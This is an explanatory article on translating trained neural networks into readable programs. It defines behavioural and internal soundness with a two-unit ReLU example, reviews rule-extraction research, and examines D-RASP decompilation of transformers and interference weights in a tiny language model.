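# Sound and unsound translations of a neural network into a readable program, and how to tell them apart

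## What a translation is and what makes it sound

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. After that the weights stay fixed, and the same input always gives the same output. Someone who has the weights can compute any of the network's outputs and still understand very little about how the network produces them, because the weights are thousands or billions of unnamed numbers that all act together.

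Researchers have tried for almost forty years to rewrite trained networks as something a person can read, such as a list of if-then rules, a formula or a short program. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers, dated the first method to 1988, and found that most of the methods suit only shallow networks, which have few layers. A network seldom has just one plausible rewriting, and several may agree with the network on every input tested but contradict one another on other inputs. A *candidate translation* is any program that someone proposes as an account of what a given network does, whether or not it is right. The usual word for a right translation is *sound*, and telling sound translations from unsound ones requires an exact definition of the word.

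### Networks and programs

The smallest part of a network is the unit, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. If *a* is the list of numbers that comes out of one layer, the next layer computes σ(W*a* + *b*), where W is a table of weights, *b* is a list of biases and σ is the nonlinear function. The whole network is a chain of these steps, and two trained networks of the same design differ only in their weights and biases.

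The transformer, the design behind today's language models, adds another kind of part, the *attention head*. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each position. In every layer, attention heads copy information from some positions to others, in proportions that depend on the tokens, and a small network of ordinary units then updates the list at each position. The final list at the last position is used to compute a score for every possible next token. A transformer is still a function with fixed weights, so the same definitions of soundness apply, with token sequences as inputs instead of points.

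A readable program reaches its output through intermediate steps that have names and meanings. For example, a program might return 1 when exactly one of two switches is on. It could set *count* to the number of switches that are on, set *both* to 1 if *count* is 2 and to 0 otherwise, and return *count* − 2 × *both*. A reader can check each line separately. The units in the middle of a network have no such labels, and whether any label fits them is a factual question about that network.

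### Agreement on every input

A candidate translation P of a network N needs two further things before anyone can judge it. One is a *domain* D, the set of inputs on which the translation is supposed to hold. The other is a *tolerance* ε, the largest difference in output that still counts as agreement. P is *behaviourally sound* for N on D with tolerance ε if

|P(x) − N(x)| ≤ ε for every x in D.

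The inequality must hold for every input in D, so a single input that breaks it, called a *counterexample*, makes P unsound. *Match accuracy*, the share of tested inputs on which the program and the network give the same answer, is a weaker measure. An unsound program can have a match accuracy of 99.9 per cent, or even 100 per cent if the tests miss all the counterexamples.

A network with two hidden units (units between input and output) is enough to show how much depends on the domain:

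N(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1)

Suppose at first that x and y can only be 0 or 1. At (0, 0) both units give 0, so N is 0. At (1, 0) and (0, 1) the left-hand unit gives 1 and the right-hand unit gives 0, so N is 1. At (1, 1) the units give 2 and 1, so N is 2 − 2 = 0. The translation "x OR y" is therefore correct for the first three inputs but wrong at (1, 1), where OR gives 1.

The formula |x − y| fixes this. It matches N on all four Boolean inputs (those made of zeros and ones), so it is sound on that domain with a tolerance of zero. But if x and y can take any value between 0 and 1, the formula and the network disagree everywhere inside the unit square, and the gap at each point is twice the distance to the nearest edge. At (0.5, 0.5), for example, the network gives 1 and the formula gives 0. Testing only the corners would never reveal this disagreement, though almost any point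 drawn at random from the square would.

Another candidate is 1 − |1 − *s*|, where *s* = x + y. Its graph against *s* is shaped like a tent. When *s* is between 0 and 1, the right-hand unit is off, so N equals *s*, and the tent formula gives 1 − (1 − *s*) = *s* as well. When *s* is above 1, N equals *s* − 2(*s* − 1) = 2 − *s*, and so does the tent formula. The two therefore agree on the whole unit square. When *s* is negative, both hidden units are off and N is 0, but the tent formula still gives *s*, which is −2 at (−1, −1).

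| Input | Network N | x OR y | Difference formula | Tent formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | undefined | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | undefined | 0 | −2 |

Whether the tent formula is a sound translation of N therefore depends on the domain. It is sound on the unit square but not on the whole plane. Soundness also depends on the tolerance. With ε = 0.1, the tent formula is sound wherever x + y is at least −0.1. With ε = 0.5, a program that always returns 0.5 is sound on the unit square, because N stays between 0 and 1 there. A tolerance therefore means little unless the reader knows how much the network's output varies.

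### Agreement on the way to the output

Behavioural soundness concerns only outputs. A program is *internally sound* if it is behaviourally sound and its intermediate values correspond to states of the network that play the same causal role.

In the Boolean case, the program with *count* and *both* fits the network closely. On all four inputs, the left-hand unit equals *count*, the right-hand unit equals *both*, and the network combines them with the same coefficients as the program, 1 and −2. The formula |x − y| gives the same four outputs, but it computes them from the difference x − y, which is 1 at (1, 0) and −1 at (0, 1). The hidden layer is in the same state at those two inputs, so nothing in it can represent that difference. The formula is therefore a sound account of the network's outputs on the four inputs but a false account of how the network reaches them.

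Matching values are evidence of a correspondence but don't prove it, because a unit can carry a value that the rest of the network never uses. This is why the definition includes the word "causal", and why the usual test is to replace an internal value mid-run in both the network and the program, then compare their outputs.

Researchers who extract rules have known of this distinction for some time but have had few ways to measure it. They call a method *pedagogical* if it treats the network as a black box and *decompositional* if it extracts rules unit by unit and then joins them. Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, warns that rules can reproduce a network's conclusions without reproducing its reasoning, and gives legal cases as a setting where the reasoning matters as much as the result. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules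 from Tree Ensembles* (2024), which deals with collections of decision trees, distinguishes "internal" fidelity from agreement of outputs and describes it as notably hard to assess. The general-purpose check it describes compares which input features matter most in the original model and in the extracted one. This check is too weak to show that |x − y| is not how the example network computes its output, because x and y matter equally in both.

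### Readability is a separate property

Neither kind of soundness makes a program easy to read. A program that copies a network's weights line by line is sound in both senses, on every domain, with a tolerance of zero, but it is no clearer than the network. The program "x OR y" is easy to read but unsound. Odense makes the same point about readability with a lookup table. Any network whose units take finitely many values can be translated exactly into logical rules by listing every input next to its output, but the table can be huge. A unit with two on/off inputs needs four lines, and one with thirty needs more than a billion.

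*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) set out criteria for judging extracted rules that separate readability from agreement with the network. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) called this the prevailing scheme and restated its four criteria. *Fidelity*, an older name for match accuracy, is the share of test examples on which the rules and the network give the same answer. *Accuracy* is the share on which the rules give the correct answer. *Consistency* means that rules from separate training runs classify the test examples the same way. *Comprehensibility* depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

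Zhou's own contribution was to notice that fidelity and accuracy conflict. When the network gets a test example wrong, rules that copy the mistake lose accuracy, and rules that correct it lose fidelity. Someone who wants a good, readable classifier can ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the network should ignore accuracy. Zhou even thinks it undesirable for rules meant for understanding to do better than the network, since they then fail to show how it works. A translation is meant to help us understand the network, so it has to reproduce the network's errors.

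Comprehensibility has held up less well as a measure. Rules and conditions are easy to count, but the count doesn't reflect what the reader knows. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Regression Gradients*, lists context as a requirement alongside simple building blocks and short length. The physics formula λ = h/p is very short, but it means nothing to someone who doesn't know what the letters stand for.

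Some networks may also have no translation that is both short and sound. Odense distinguishes the errors caused by forcing continuous values into a few discrete ones, by the extraction algorithm or the form of rule it searches for, and by a limit on length. A finer division of the values or a better algorithm can reduce the first two, but Odense regards the error due to length as a property of the network itself.

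### True rules that leave gaps

In logic, a proof system is sound if it proves only truths and complete if it proves all of them. Similarly, in software analysis, an analysis is sound if everything it concludes about a program holds in every possible run. If a sound analyser concludes that a program never divides by zero, no run will do so, but its warnings may be false alarms. Soundness in both fields rules out false conclusions, but it allows many true ones to be missed.

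In rule extraction, too, a rule can be correct without covering every input. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) defines a rule as a statement of the form φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), meaning that if the input satisfies the condition φ, the output satisfies the condition ψ. The rule is correct if this holds for every input. "If x + y ≤ 0, the output is 0" is a correct rule about the two-unit network, but within the unit square it applies only at the corner (0, 0). Wurm therefore also wants a set of rules to cover every input and stay small, although correctness alone already takes a lot of computation to check. El Mekkaoui and colleagues use *completeness* for the share of inputs that the rules cover. Wurm avoids the term because earlier authors often used it for agreement with the training data rather than with the network.

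Behavioural soundness is the stricter notion, because a program must return an output for every input in its domain. To turn a set of rules into a program, someone must add a default answer for the inputs that no rule covers, and that default may be wrong even if every rule is right.

Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, proved an extraction method sound in the logician's sense, meaning that every rule it extracts is true of the network. The method arranges the network's possible input vectors in a partial order and uses the order to cut down the search. Where switching on more inputs can only raise the output, once one vector turns the output on, every vector above it must do so too, and the search can skip them. For a restricted class that they call regular networks, they proved the method both sound and complete. For other networks,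 the method extracts rules from the regular subnetworks they contain and combines them in a way that preserves soundness. D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (1998), in an earlier report on the same method, also titled *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, state more plainly that completeness is lost in this case. The 2001 paper reports "very high fidelity" in its experiments, which is about what one would expect from true but incomplete rules, though such rules don't guarantee anything higher. The approach also doesn't extend easily to large networks. *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (2019), a survey, describes combinatorial methods as poorly suited to the dimensions of current networks.

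An experiment from the mid-1990s shows how large the gaps can be. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun trained a network with only five hidden units to model a robot arm with five joints, and then looked for rules that separate safe joint positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. Each rule gave a range for some of the joint angles and a verdict. To verify a rule, Thrun's procedure assumed the opposite verdict and calculated the ranges of activity this would force on the units of each layer. If the ranges contradicted one another, the rule was proven. Some of the rules were general. One, which put upper limits on two joint angles and ignored the other three, covered 17.1 per cent of all configurations.

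The first ten rules covered 30.2 per cent of the space on average, the first hundred 47.8 per cent, the first thousand 61.6 per cent, and the first ten thousand 84.4 per cent. Each rule describes a box, but the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, so the boxes get smaller near the boundary and no finite number of them can fill the space. Every rule is true, but even ten thousand rules, too many for a person to read, leave more than 15 per cent of the input space uncovered. Thrun doubted that compact and accurate rules exist for arbitrary networks, and concluded that "Neural networks are their own best description".

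### What counts as the same

The inequality |P(x) − N(x)| ≤ ε requires a translation to reproduce the network's output to within ε, but often only the decision based on that output matters. Suppose the two-unit network is used as a classifier that answers "yes" when N is above 0.5, and a translation counts as sound if it always gives the same answer. The tent formula is then sound on the whole plane. At (−1, −1) it gives −2 where the network gives 0, but both mean "no", and the same is true at every other point whose coordinates have a negative sum. The formula |x − y| still gives the wrong answer at the centre of the square.

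Wetzel defines a notion of sameness that lies between these two. Suppose the true boundary between two classes is g(x) = 1 for some formula g. A network that learns the boundary from labelled examples could classify equally well by computing g cubed or some other distorted version of g. Wetzel writes the network as F(x) = sigmoid(φ(g(x))), where the sigmoid is the final function that squeezes the result between 0 and 1 and φ is an unknown distortion. Removing the sigmoid leaves a function f, and Wetzel puts f and g in one equivalence class if f(x) = φ(g(x)) for some invertible φ. Each can then be recovered from the other, so they carry the same information about the input. The network determines the class but not which of its members is "the" formula.

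Wetzel uses derivatives because searching over all possible distortions would be infeasible. The chain rule gives ∇f = φ′(g)∇g, so the gradients of f and g, the directions in which each rises fastest, are parallel at every point. A search program can therefore look for a short formula whose gradients point the same way as the network's, without finding φ. Wetzel also argues for the converse, that functions with matching gradient directions always belong to one class, which holds in simple cases but fails in some others. For example, if g has two separate peaks, a function can stretch one and not the other. Its gradients still line up with those of g, but no single φ turns g into that function.

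The experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units and six artificial data sets, of two to six variables, whose true boundaries Wetzel knew in advance. For the boundary x₁² + 2x₂² = 1, the search returned x₁² + 2x₂². The 1 is missing because adding a constant to a formula does not change its gradients, so the threshold has to be fitted again, which Wetzel considers a minor job. On the hardest data set, the true formula divides x₁x₂ by a sum of squares and sets the result equal to 1. The search returned x₁x₂ minus that sum of squares, which Wetzel records as a failure to learn the division. But because the sum of squares is positive, the quotient is at least 1 exactly when the difference is at least 0, so with a threshold of zero the returned formula gives the same boundary as the true one. The two formulas give identical classifications but belong to different equivalence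 classes, because away from the boundary the value of one does not determine the value of the other.

A formula found in this way also doesn't show how the network computes its output. Wetzel calls the approach functional rather than mechanistic, because many differently wired networks compute the same f and the method does not distinguish between them. It therefore leaves open whether the translation is internally sound. The search used only points where the network's output was between 0.0001 and 0.9999, so it is also unclear whether the formula holds elsewhere. Wetzel does not know why a unit should follow the formula far from the boundary, where examples that the network already classifies correctly have very little effect on training.

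## Exact translations, and what is lost when they are shortened

It is often easy to translate a trained network exactly, by rearranging its calculation into a program with the same outputs, but the program is usually much too long to read. Shortening it is the hard part, and usually means giving up the proof that the program agrees with the network and measuring the agreement instead.

### Trees, automata and formulas

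The two-unit network from the previous section, N(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1), has an exact translation into a decision tree, a program that applies yes-or-no tests and then a formula. The first test is whether x + y is above 0. If it isn't, both units are off and the output is 0. If it is, the second test is whether x + y is above 1. The output is 2 − x − y if it is and x + y if it isn't. This tree matches the network on the whole plane, including the region where the tent formula failed.

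The construction extends to any network of ReLU units, as Aytekin showed in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022). Each test determines whether one unit is on or off. Once the state of every first-layer unit is known, that layer only multiplies and adds, so the state of a second-layer unit depends on a weighted sum of the original inputs, which the next test can use. By the last layer, the whole network reduces to one weighted sum, which becomes the formula at the end of the branch. The translation is exact, although rounding in computer arithmetic may make the two versions differ slightly in their final digits.

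The problem with an exact translation is the number of branches. A network with *n* units has 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, though some never occur. In the example, no input turns the right-hand unit on while the left-hand unit is off. In a single layer of 20 units with two inputs, each unit switches on along a line in the plane, and 20 lines divide a plane into at most 211 regions. With ten inputs, the maximum is 616,666 regions, and each region needs its own branch. The tests are no easier to read than the units they came from, since each is a weighted sum of all the inputs. In an image classifier, each test could involve hundreds of pixels.

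Binarized networks, whose units can take only two values, have another exact translation if they read their input one symbol at a time. The new state of the units then depends only on the old state and the latest symbol, so the network is a *finite automaton*, a program with a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol. A single unit that flips whenever a 1 arrives gives an automaton with two states, which is easy to recognize as a test of whether the number of ones is odd. Fifty units can give more than a quadrillion states. A standard algorithm can shorten an automaton without changing its behaviour, by merging any two states that lead to the same outputs whatever symbols follow. The result is the smallest automaton with that behaviour, but it may still be enormous, and the algorithm needs the long version as its starting point.

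Theorists have also translated transformers into logical formulas, usually assuming that the network stores its numbers with limited precision. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* that these translations usually need one formula for each number in the list that the transformer keeps at every position. A wider network therefore needs more formulas, and the formulas generally have no clear meaning because the individual numbers don't either. The paper's method avoids this by tracking tokens and positions, which a reader can name.

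### The operations of D-RASP

RASP is a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced it in 2021, and theorists have mostly used it to work out what transformers can compute. Huang and colleagues instead wanted to recover a program from a trained network, a process they call *decompiling*. They defined a dialect, D-RASP, for transformers built like GPT-2, a language model whose design is common in interpretability research.

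Every D-RASP program starts with two variables, *token* and *pos*. At each position, *token* is a list with one entry for every possible token: 1 for the token at that position and 0 for all others. The variable *pos* encodes the position number in the same way. The program builds everything else from these two variables with four operations.

**Select** gives a score to pairs of positions. It takes a query variable *q*, a key variable *k* and a table of numbers A, and the score that position *i* gives to position *s* is

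α(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s)

When each variable contains a single 1, this formula looks up one entry of A. If both variables are *token* and A has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the score is 1 when the two tokens are the same and 0 when they differ. If both are *pos* and the ones are one place off the diagonal, each position picks out the position before it. A simpler version scores the key alone.

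**Aggregate** uses the scores to take a weighted average of some variable *u* over the current position and all earlier ones:

v(i) = Σ w(i, s) u(s), where w(i, s) = exp(α(i, s)) / Σ exp(α(i, s′))

The weights are positive and add up to 1, and a position that scores much higher than the rest gets nearly all the weight. Without a selector, every position gets equal weight. An attention head does the same thing as select and aggregate together.

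**Element-wise operations** apply a function to the variables at each position separately. They represent the MLP, the small network of ordinary units in each layer. The function can be anything, including the trained MLP itself.

**Project** multiplies a variable by a table to give a score for each possible next token. The last line of the program adds up these scores and converts them into probabilities.

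### What the theorem covers

*Layer norm*, one part of a GPT-2-style transformer, doesn't fit this scheme well. It subtracts the mean from the list of numbers at a position and divides the result by its standard deviation, which changes from input to input. In the *linearized* version, a constant replaces this divisor. Huang and colleagues proved that any GPT-2-style transformer with linearized layer norm has a D-RASP program with exactly the same outputs, and the proof shows how to write the program from the weights.

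The recipe mostly consists of multiplying out brackets. Before the first layer, the list at each position is the sum of a token part and a position part. An attention score is a product of two such sums, one for each position involved. Expanding it gives four products (token with token, token with position, and so on), and each becomes one select. A weighted average of a sum equals the sum of the weighted averages, so the head's output splits into one aggregate for tokens and one for positions. The MLP can't be split this way because it is not linear, so it becomes a single element-wise operation on everything available at that point. The next layer repeats the process on a longer sum.

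At every layer, the network's internal list can be computed exactly from the program's variables by multiplying and adding. The theorem therefore shows that the full program matches the linearized network at each step, not only in its outputs, which makes it internally sound.

The translated program is also very long. For a network with one layer and one head, the recipe gives 13 lines. A layer with H heads turns *v* variables into (H + 1)*v* + 1, because the old variables remain, each head adds an averaged copy of every one, and the MLP adds one more. Each head also needs a select for every pair of variables, so the number of selects grows with the square of *v*. With four heads per layer, the number of variables grows from 2 to 11, 56, 281 and 1,406 over four layers. The paper's line-counting formula gives 38 lines for a one-layer network with four heads and 331,700 for a four-layer network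 with four heads per layer. The fourth layer accounts for over 95 per cent of the larger program. For the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, the same formula gives more than 10²⁶ lines.

Huang and colleagues report 56 lines for the one-layer network and 16,201,616 for the four-layer network. These larger numbers include a further step that splits each MLP into functions of one variable. This makes the program easier to prune and interpret, but the new functions have to be trained to imitate the original MLP, so the theorem doesn't cover this step.

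The theorem covers only the linearized network, not the original. Whether a trained network tolerates the change has to be measured. Layer norm is linearized to keep the program readable. D-RASP could express ordinary layer norm exactly, since layer norm works on one position at a time and an element-wise operation can be any function of that kind. But everything computed after it would then be in the network's own unlabelled coordinates instead of in tokens and positions.

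### Shortening the program

Most of the shortening comes from *causal pruning*, which puts a gate on each connection in the network. When a gate is closed, a constant replaces whatever the connection carried. The constant is the same for every input and position, so the connection no longer carries any information. Training adjusts the gates and constants together, penalizing every open gate and any difference between the output probabilities of the pruned and original networks. A heavier penalty on open gates gives a shorter but usually less accurate program.

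Nobody could write out 16 million lines and test them one at a time, so the method prunes large blocks before single lines. It first prunes connections between whole heads and MLPs, where closing one gate can remove thousands of lines. It then separates the surviving connections into individual paths through the network and prunes those. Finally, it prunes the products of queries and keys, which correspond to single selects.

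Researchers use similar methods to look for *circuits*, subsets of a network's units and connections that are said to produce a behaviour. A circuit usually applies to one input template of fixed length, whereas a line of D-RASP applies at every position of an input of any length. For example, a circuit that copies a string might need connections to every position where the relevant token could be, but the D-RASP program needs only one aggregate.

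The pruned program differs from the exact program in more than its missing lines, because its replacement constants and new layer norm divisors were trained to make it imitate the network. Good agreement therefore shows that the remaining parts are enough to reproduce the network's behaviour once these values have been tuned.

The last stage replaces learned parts with simple ones from a library. The library includes "leave the input unchanged" and "keep only the largest entry" for element-wise operations, and "same token", "previous position" and "attend to the start of the sequence" for the tables in select and project. A replacement stays if match accuracy remains high enough. If nothing in the library fits a table, further training pushes the table's entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers. An MLP that nothing fits stays as it is, and a person has to work out what it does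 from examples of its inputs and outputs.

| Step | What changes | Basis for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Linearize layer norm | Trained constants replace the changing divisor | Measurement |
| Rewrite as D-RASP | Only the notation | Theorem |
| Prune | Trained constants replace most connections | Measurement |
| Split the MLPs | New functions imitate the old ones | Measurement |
| Use the library | Simple parts replace learned ones | Measurement |

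Only one of the five steps has a proof behind it, and it is the step that makes the program longer.

### A three-line program

One of the tasks is to find the most frequent letter in a string. The input has a start marker, a random string over 26 letters and a separator, and the network has to give the answer after the separator. Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer and a four-layer network on this task, both with four heads per layer and lists of 256 numbers at each position. The programs of 56 and 16,201,616 lines both shrank to the same three lines, which in plainer notation are:

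```
share  = average of token over all positions so far
score  = 10,000 × share for letters, 0 for markers
answer = softmax(score)
```

The string "o b r o" has six tokens including the two markers, so the share is 2/6 for *o* and 1/6 for each of *b*, *r*, the start marker and the separator. The second line turns these shares into scores of about 3,333 for *o*, 1,667 for *b* and *r*, and 0 for the markers. The scores are large because the library scales its tables by 10,000, so that the softmax gives practically all the probability to the highest score, here that of *o*. The markers need a score of zero because otherwise, in a string with a single letter, the letter would tie with both markers.

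The program also shows what the network doesn't need for this task. It has no select, so the order of the letters doesn't affect its answer. It has no element-wise operation, so no MLP contributes more than a constant. In the four-layer network, one attention head out of sixteen is enough.

The final programs match the one-layer network on 99 per cent of sampled inputs and the four-layer network on 100 per cent after rounding. By design, every string in the task has a unique most frequent letter, and the program always returns it, since the letter with the highest count also has the highest share. The one-layer network got only 98.4 per cent of the strings with lengths from 101 to 150 right. Since the program is always right, it disagrees with the network on exactly the strings the network gets wrong. This is the conflict between fidelity and accuracy that Zhou described. The program does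 the task better than the network, so it doesn't explain why the network fails on those strings.

Another extracted program copies a string in which no token repeats. It first labels each position with the token just before it. Then it finds the position whose label is the current token and outputs the token there. If the string is "1 3 4 2" and the program has just output 3, it finds the position labelled 3 and outputs 4. Interpretability researchers call this mechanism an *induction head*, and theorists had already proposed it as how transformers would do this task. The network had two layers with one head each, and the final program matched it on 94 per cent of inputs. If a token occurred twice, two positions would carry the same label and the program would average the tokens at those positions. None of the tested strings contained a repeat, so the match rate doesn't show whether the network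 would do the same.

Some of the other programs are harder to read than their length suggests. The one for sorting numbers has five lines, but its select uses a learned 154-by-154 table, and its element-wise operation is still the trained MLP. Huang and colleagues interpret both by inspection. The table gives high scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one, and the MLP appears to pick out the strongest candidate.

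One nine-line program copies strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens occurs twice. One of its variables has an entry for every combination of three tokens, 8,000 in all, so the table that compares two such variables has 64 million entries. A GPT-2-style network of the size used, with two layers and a width of 256, has fewer than two million weights. The table has a pattern that can be described in a sentence, but the line count doesn't show how much the reader has to take on trust. The method extracted a simpler program, with no combined variable and a match accuracy of 99 per cent, from an earlier checkpoint of the same training run, when the network already did the task almost perfectly.

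### What counts as success

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. The networks had one, two or four layers, up to four heads per layer, and widths of 16, 64 or 256. They were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150. A network *length-generalizes* if it still works on the longer inputs.

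The method decompiled a network for each of the eight algorithmic tasks on which at least one network length-generalized. It failed on the other three tasks: parity, binary addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols. It decompiled nine of the fourteen language networks that length-generalized and none of the three that didn't.

Three of the nine successes are very simple programs. In the language of strings made only of ones, either another 1 or the end may follow at every step, so the extracted program always returns the same answer. The other two programs just look up which symbols can follow the current one. None of the three uses attention, the part that distinguishes transformers from other networks.

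A translation succeeded if its match accuracy was at least 90 per cent on random inputs of up to 150 tokens. An input counted as a match only if the program and the network agreed at every position where the network had to produce an answer. This rule is strict for tasks with long outputs. Sorting 100 numbers requires 101 predictions, including the end marker. If disagreements were independent, the program would have to agree with the network on about 99.9 per cent of predictions to match it on 90 per cent of inputs. For tasks with one-token answers, such as finding the most frequent letter, the program only has to agree on 90 per cent of predictions.

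In both cases, a program can pass while disagreeing with the network on one input in ten. Such a program is unsound, though it may still be a useful approximation with a measured failure rate. The next section discusses how far that measurement can be trusted. For each network, Huang and colleagues varied the pruning penalty to get a range of programs and picked the shortest one that passed, which favours programs close to the threshold. *Decompiling Transformers*, the project page by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, lets readers switch between longer and shorter programs for the same network, so the loss of agreement depends partly on which program they choose.

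The results tables record success mainly after the first stage of pruning, and later steps can lower the score. A library table is acceptable if the program keeps 95 per cent of the match accuracy it had after pruning, and cleaning up the remaining tables may reduce that share to 91 per cent. A program that passes with 90 per cent match accuracy can therefore end up near 82 per cent under these rules. Two of the 22 published programs finished below the 90 per cent threshold, at 80 and 86 per cent. Each of their two tasks also has a program from a different network that finished above 90 per cent, so the count of eight tasks does not change. Eight programs finished at 100 per cent after rounding, and all nine language programs reached at least 98 per cent.

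### What the failures mean

Whether a network can be decompiled is linked to whether it generalizes to longer inputs, even among networks that otherwise look the same. Two networks trained to count from one number to another had the same width and the same number of layers and heads, and both were perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens. They differed only in learning rate, the size of the steps that training takes. One got 94.8 per cent of the longest inputs right and could be decompiled, while the other got none right and could not.

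Huang and colleagues read this as support for the conjecture that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks with short RASP programs. Their results suggest that networks that generalize often run such programs internally, and that the others use something more complicated. The evidence comes from a few dozen small networks, most of them selected because they generalized best on their task.

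Part of the pattern could come from the inputs chosen for the comparison. A program had to match its network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including lengths at which a network that doesn't generalize produces mostly wrong answers. Those answers may follow no simple rule, even if the network has a simple method for shorter inputs. To check this, Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens and poor beyond 100, and required a match only up to 50. Three could then be decompiled, so the long inputs had been the obstacle for them. For the other three, linearizing layer norm still brought match accuracy close to zero, so the method failed even at lengths where the networks were nearly perfect.

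We can learn more about the method from the five language networks that generalized but couldn't be decompiled. One of them had a single layer with a single head, and it scored 100 per cent at every length on the language of strings that repeat "abab". The rule for that language fits in one sentence, and anyone could write it down without looking at the network. Since the network followed the rule on essentially every tested string, the rule itself is a candidate translation with a match accuracy of about 100 per cent. A short program that matches the behaviour therefore exists, but the method couldn't derive one from the network's internal steps after linearizing layer norm.

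The same point applies to the successes. If a network does its task almost perfectly, any correct program for the task will have a high match accuracy, so that score can't be the main reason to believe an extracted program. The better reason is that the program was derived from the network's own weights through steps that each roughly preserved its behaviour. How much this shows about the network's internal workings depends on the interventions used in pruning.

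The failures also don't follow task difficulty. Four of the languages consist of balanced brackets, with maximum nesting depths of 2, 3, 4 and 12. The method worked for depths 2, 4 and 12 but not for 3, where linearizing layer norm spoiled the match. Depth 3 should be no harder than depth 12, so the cause is more likely something about that particular trained network.

Some evidence suggests that the undecompiled networks really are more tangled. When Huang and colleagues left layer norm as it was and pruned only connections between whole components, most of these networks still needed a large share of their connections to reach 90 per cent. But the gates are trained for at most 5,000 steps per stage, and a different search might find a smaller set of connections that is enough.

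A network can become accurate before it can be decompiled. Huang and colleagues could not decompile a network learning to copy strings without repeats at step 1,400, when it already got 99.2 per cent of the inputs from 51 to 100 tokens right and 81 per cent of the longest ones. They could decompile it by the end of training, when its accuracy was above 99 per cent at every length. Either the network already relied mainly on the simple mechanism at step 1,400 and the method missed it, or it had reached high accuracy by some other means and changed afterwards. They conclude only that layer norm played a significant part until late in training.

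### Networks built to be converted

One way to avoid the approximations is to train a network that is easy to convert from the start. Friedman, Wettig and Chen did this in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), and Zhang and colleagues took a related approach in *Weights to Code* (2026). Huang and colleagues describe these designs as transformer variants that use discrete values and discrete attention, and that store each head's output separately instead of adding it to a shared list.

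These restrictions remove the main obstacles to a short exact translation. If each head writes to its own place, there are no sums to multiply out. If attention picks one position instead of spreading weight over many, a select becomes a yes-or-no condition. If a function takes a few discrete values as input, a finite table describes it completely. Conversion is then mostly a matter of reading the program off the network, without tuning constants to make the two agree.

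The drawback is that the program describes the network built for the purpose. Suppose someone wants to understand an ordinary transformer that is already in use, and trains a convertible one on the same task. The new network may reach the same accuracy by a different method, and its program is then an exact translation of the wrong network. It is at best a candidate translation of the ordinary one, and needs the same tests as any other. D-RASP decompilation starts from ordinary transformers and accepts approximation as the price. (A separate line of work trains decompilers on transformers compiled from known programs, which a later section covers.)

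### Large weights that don't matter

Huang and colleagues did not apply their method to language models. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program because it learns from so much varied material, but they leave open whether parts of one might. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 article in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, gives some idea of what happens when researchers expand even a very small language model in a similar way.

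The model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no layer norm, so its paths can be multiplied out without the linearization that D-RASP needs. The researchers replaced its MLP with a *transcoder*, a model trained to imitate the MLP using 4,096 units that are easier to interpret, and kept the resulting error as a separate term. They then calculated the direct effect of every token, position and transcoder unit on every part it feeds into. They call these effects *virtual weights*, and there are about 331 million, over a hundred times the number of parameters.

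The largest virtual weights aren't necessarily the ones that matter, because the weights can't all be set independently. The direct links from the 4,096 input tokens to the 4,096 possible next tokens already make up nearly 17 million virtual weights, and all of them pass through a list of only 256 numbers. Training that strengthens a useful link inevitably changes others, and some of those can become large without serving any purpose. The researchers call a link that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions an *interference weight*.

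In the main example, the model is completing the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the right continuation is "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to a next token points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Someone who read the program by its largest weights would conclude that the model has learned a rule that "utions" follows "IN".

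To find the weights that matter, the researchers measured two other quantities. A weight's *effectiveness* is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, averaged over the training text. They estimated it as half the average variance of the weight's contributions to the scores of the possible next tokens, with each token counted according to its probability, so a large increase in the score of a very unlikely token adds little. *Helpfulness* is how much the model's prediction error rises when the weight is removed, and it is negative if the error falls.

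The "utions" weight is harmful, and it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". The "T" weight is the most effective, followed by "E", and the rest of the top few are also for plausible capital-letter endings. For "IN", a weight's size is only weakly related to its helpfulness.

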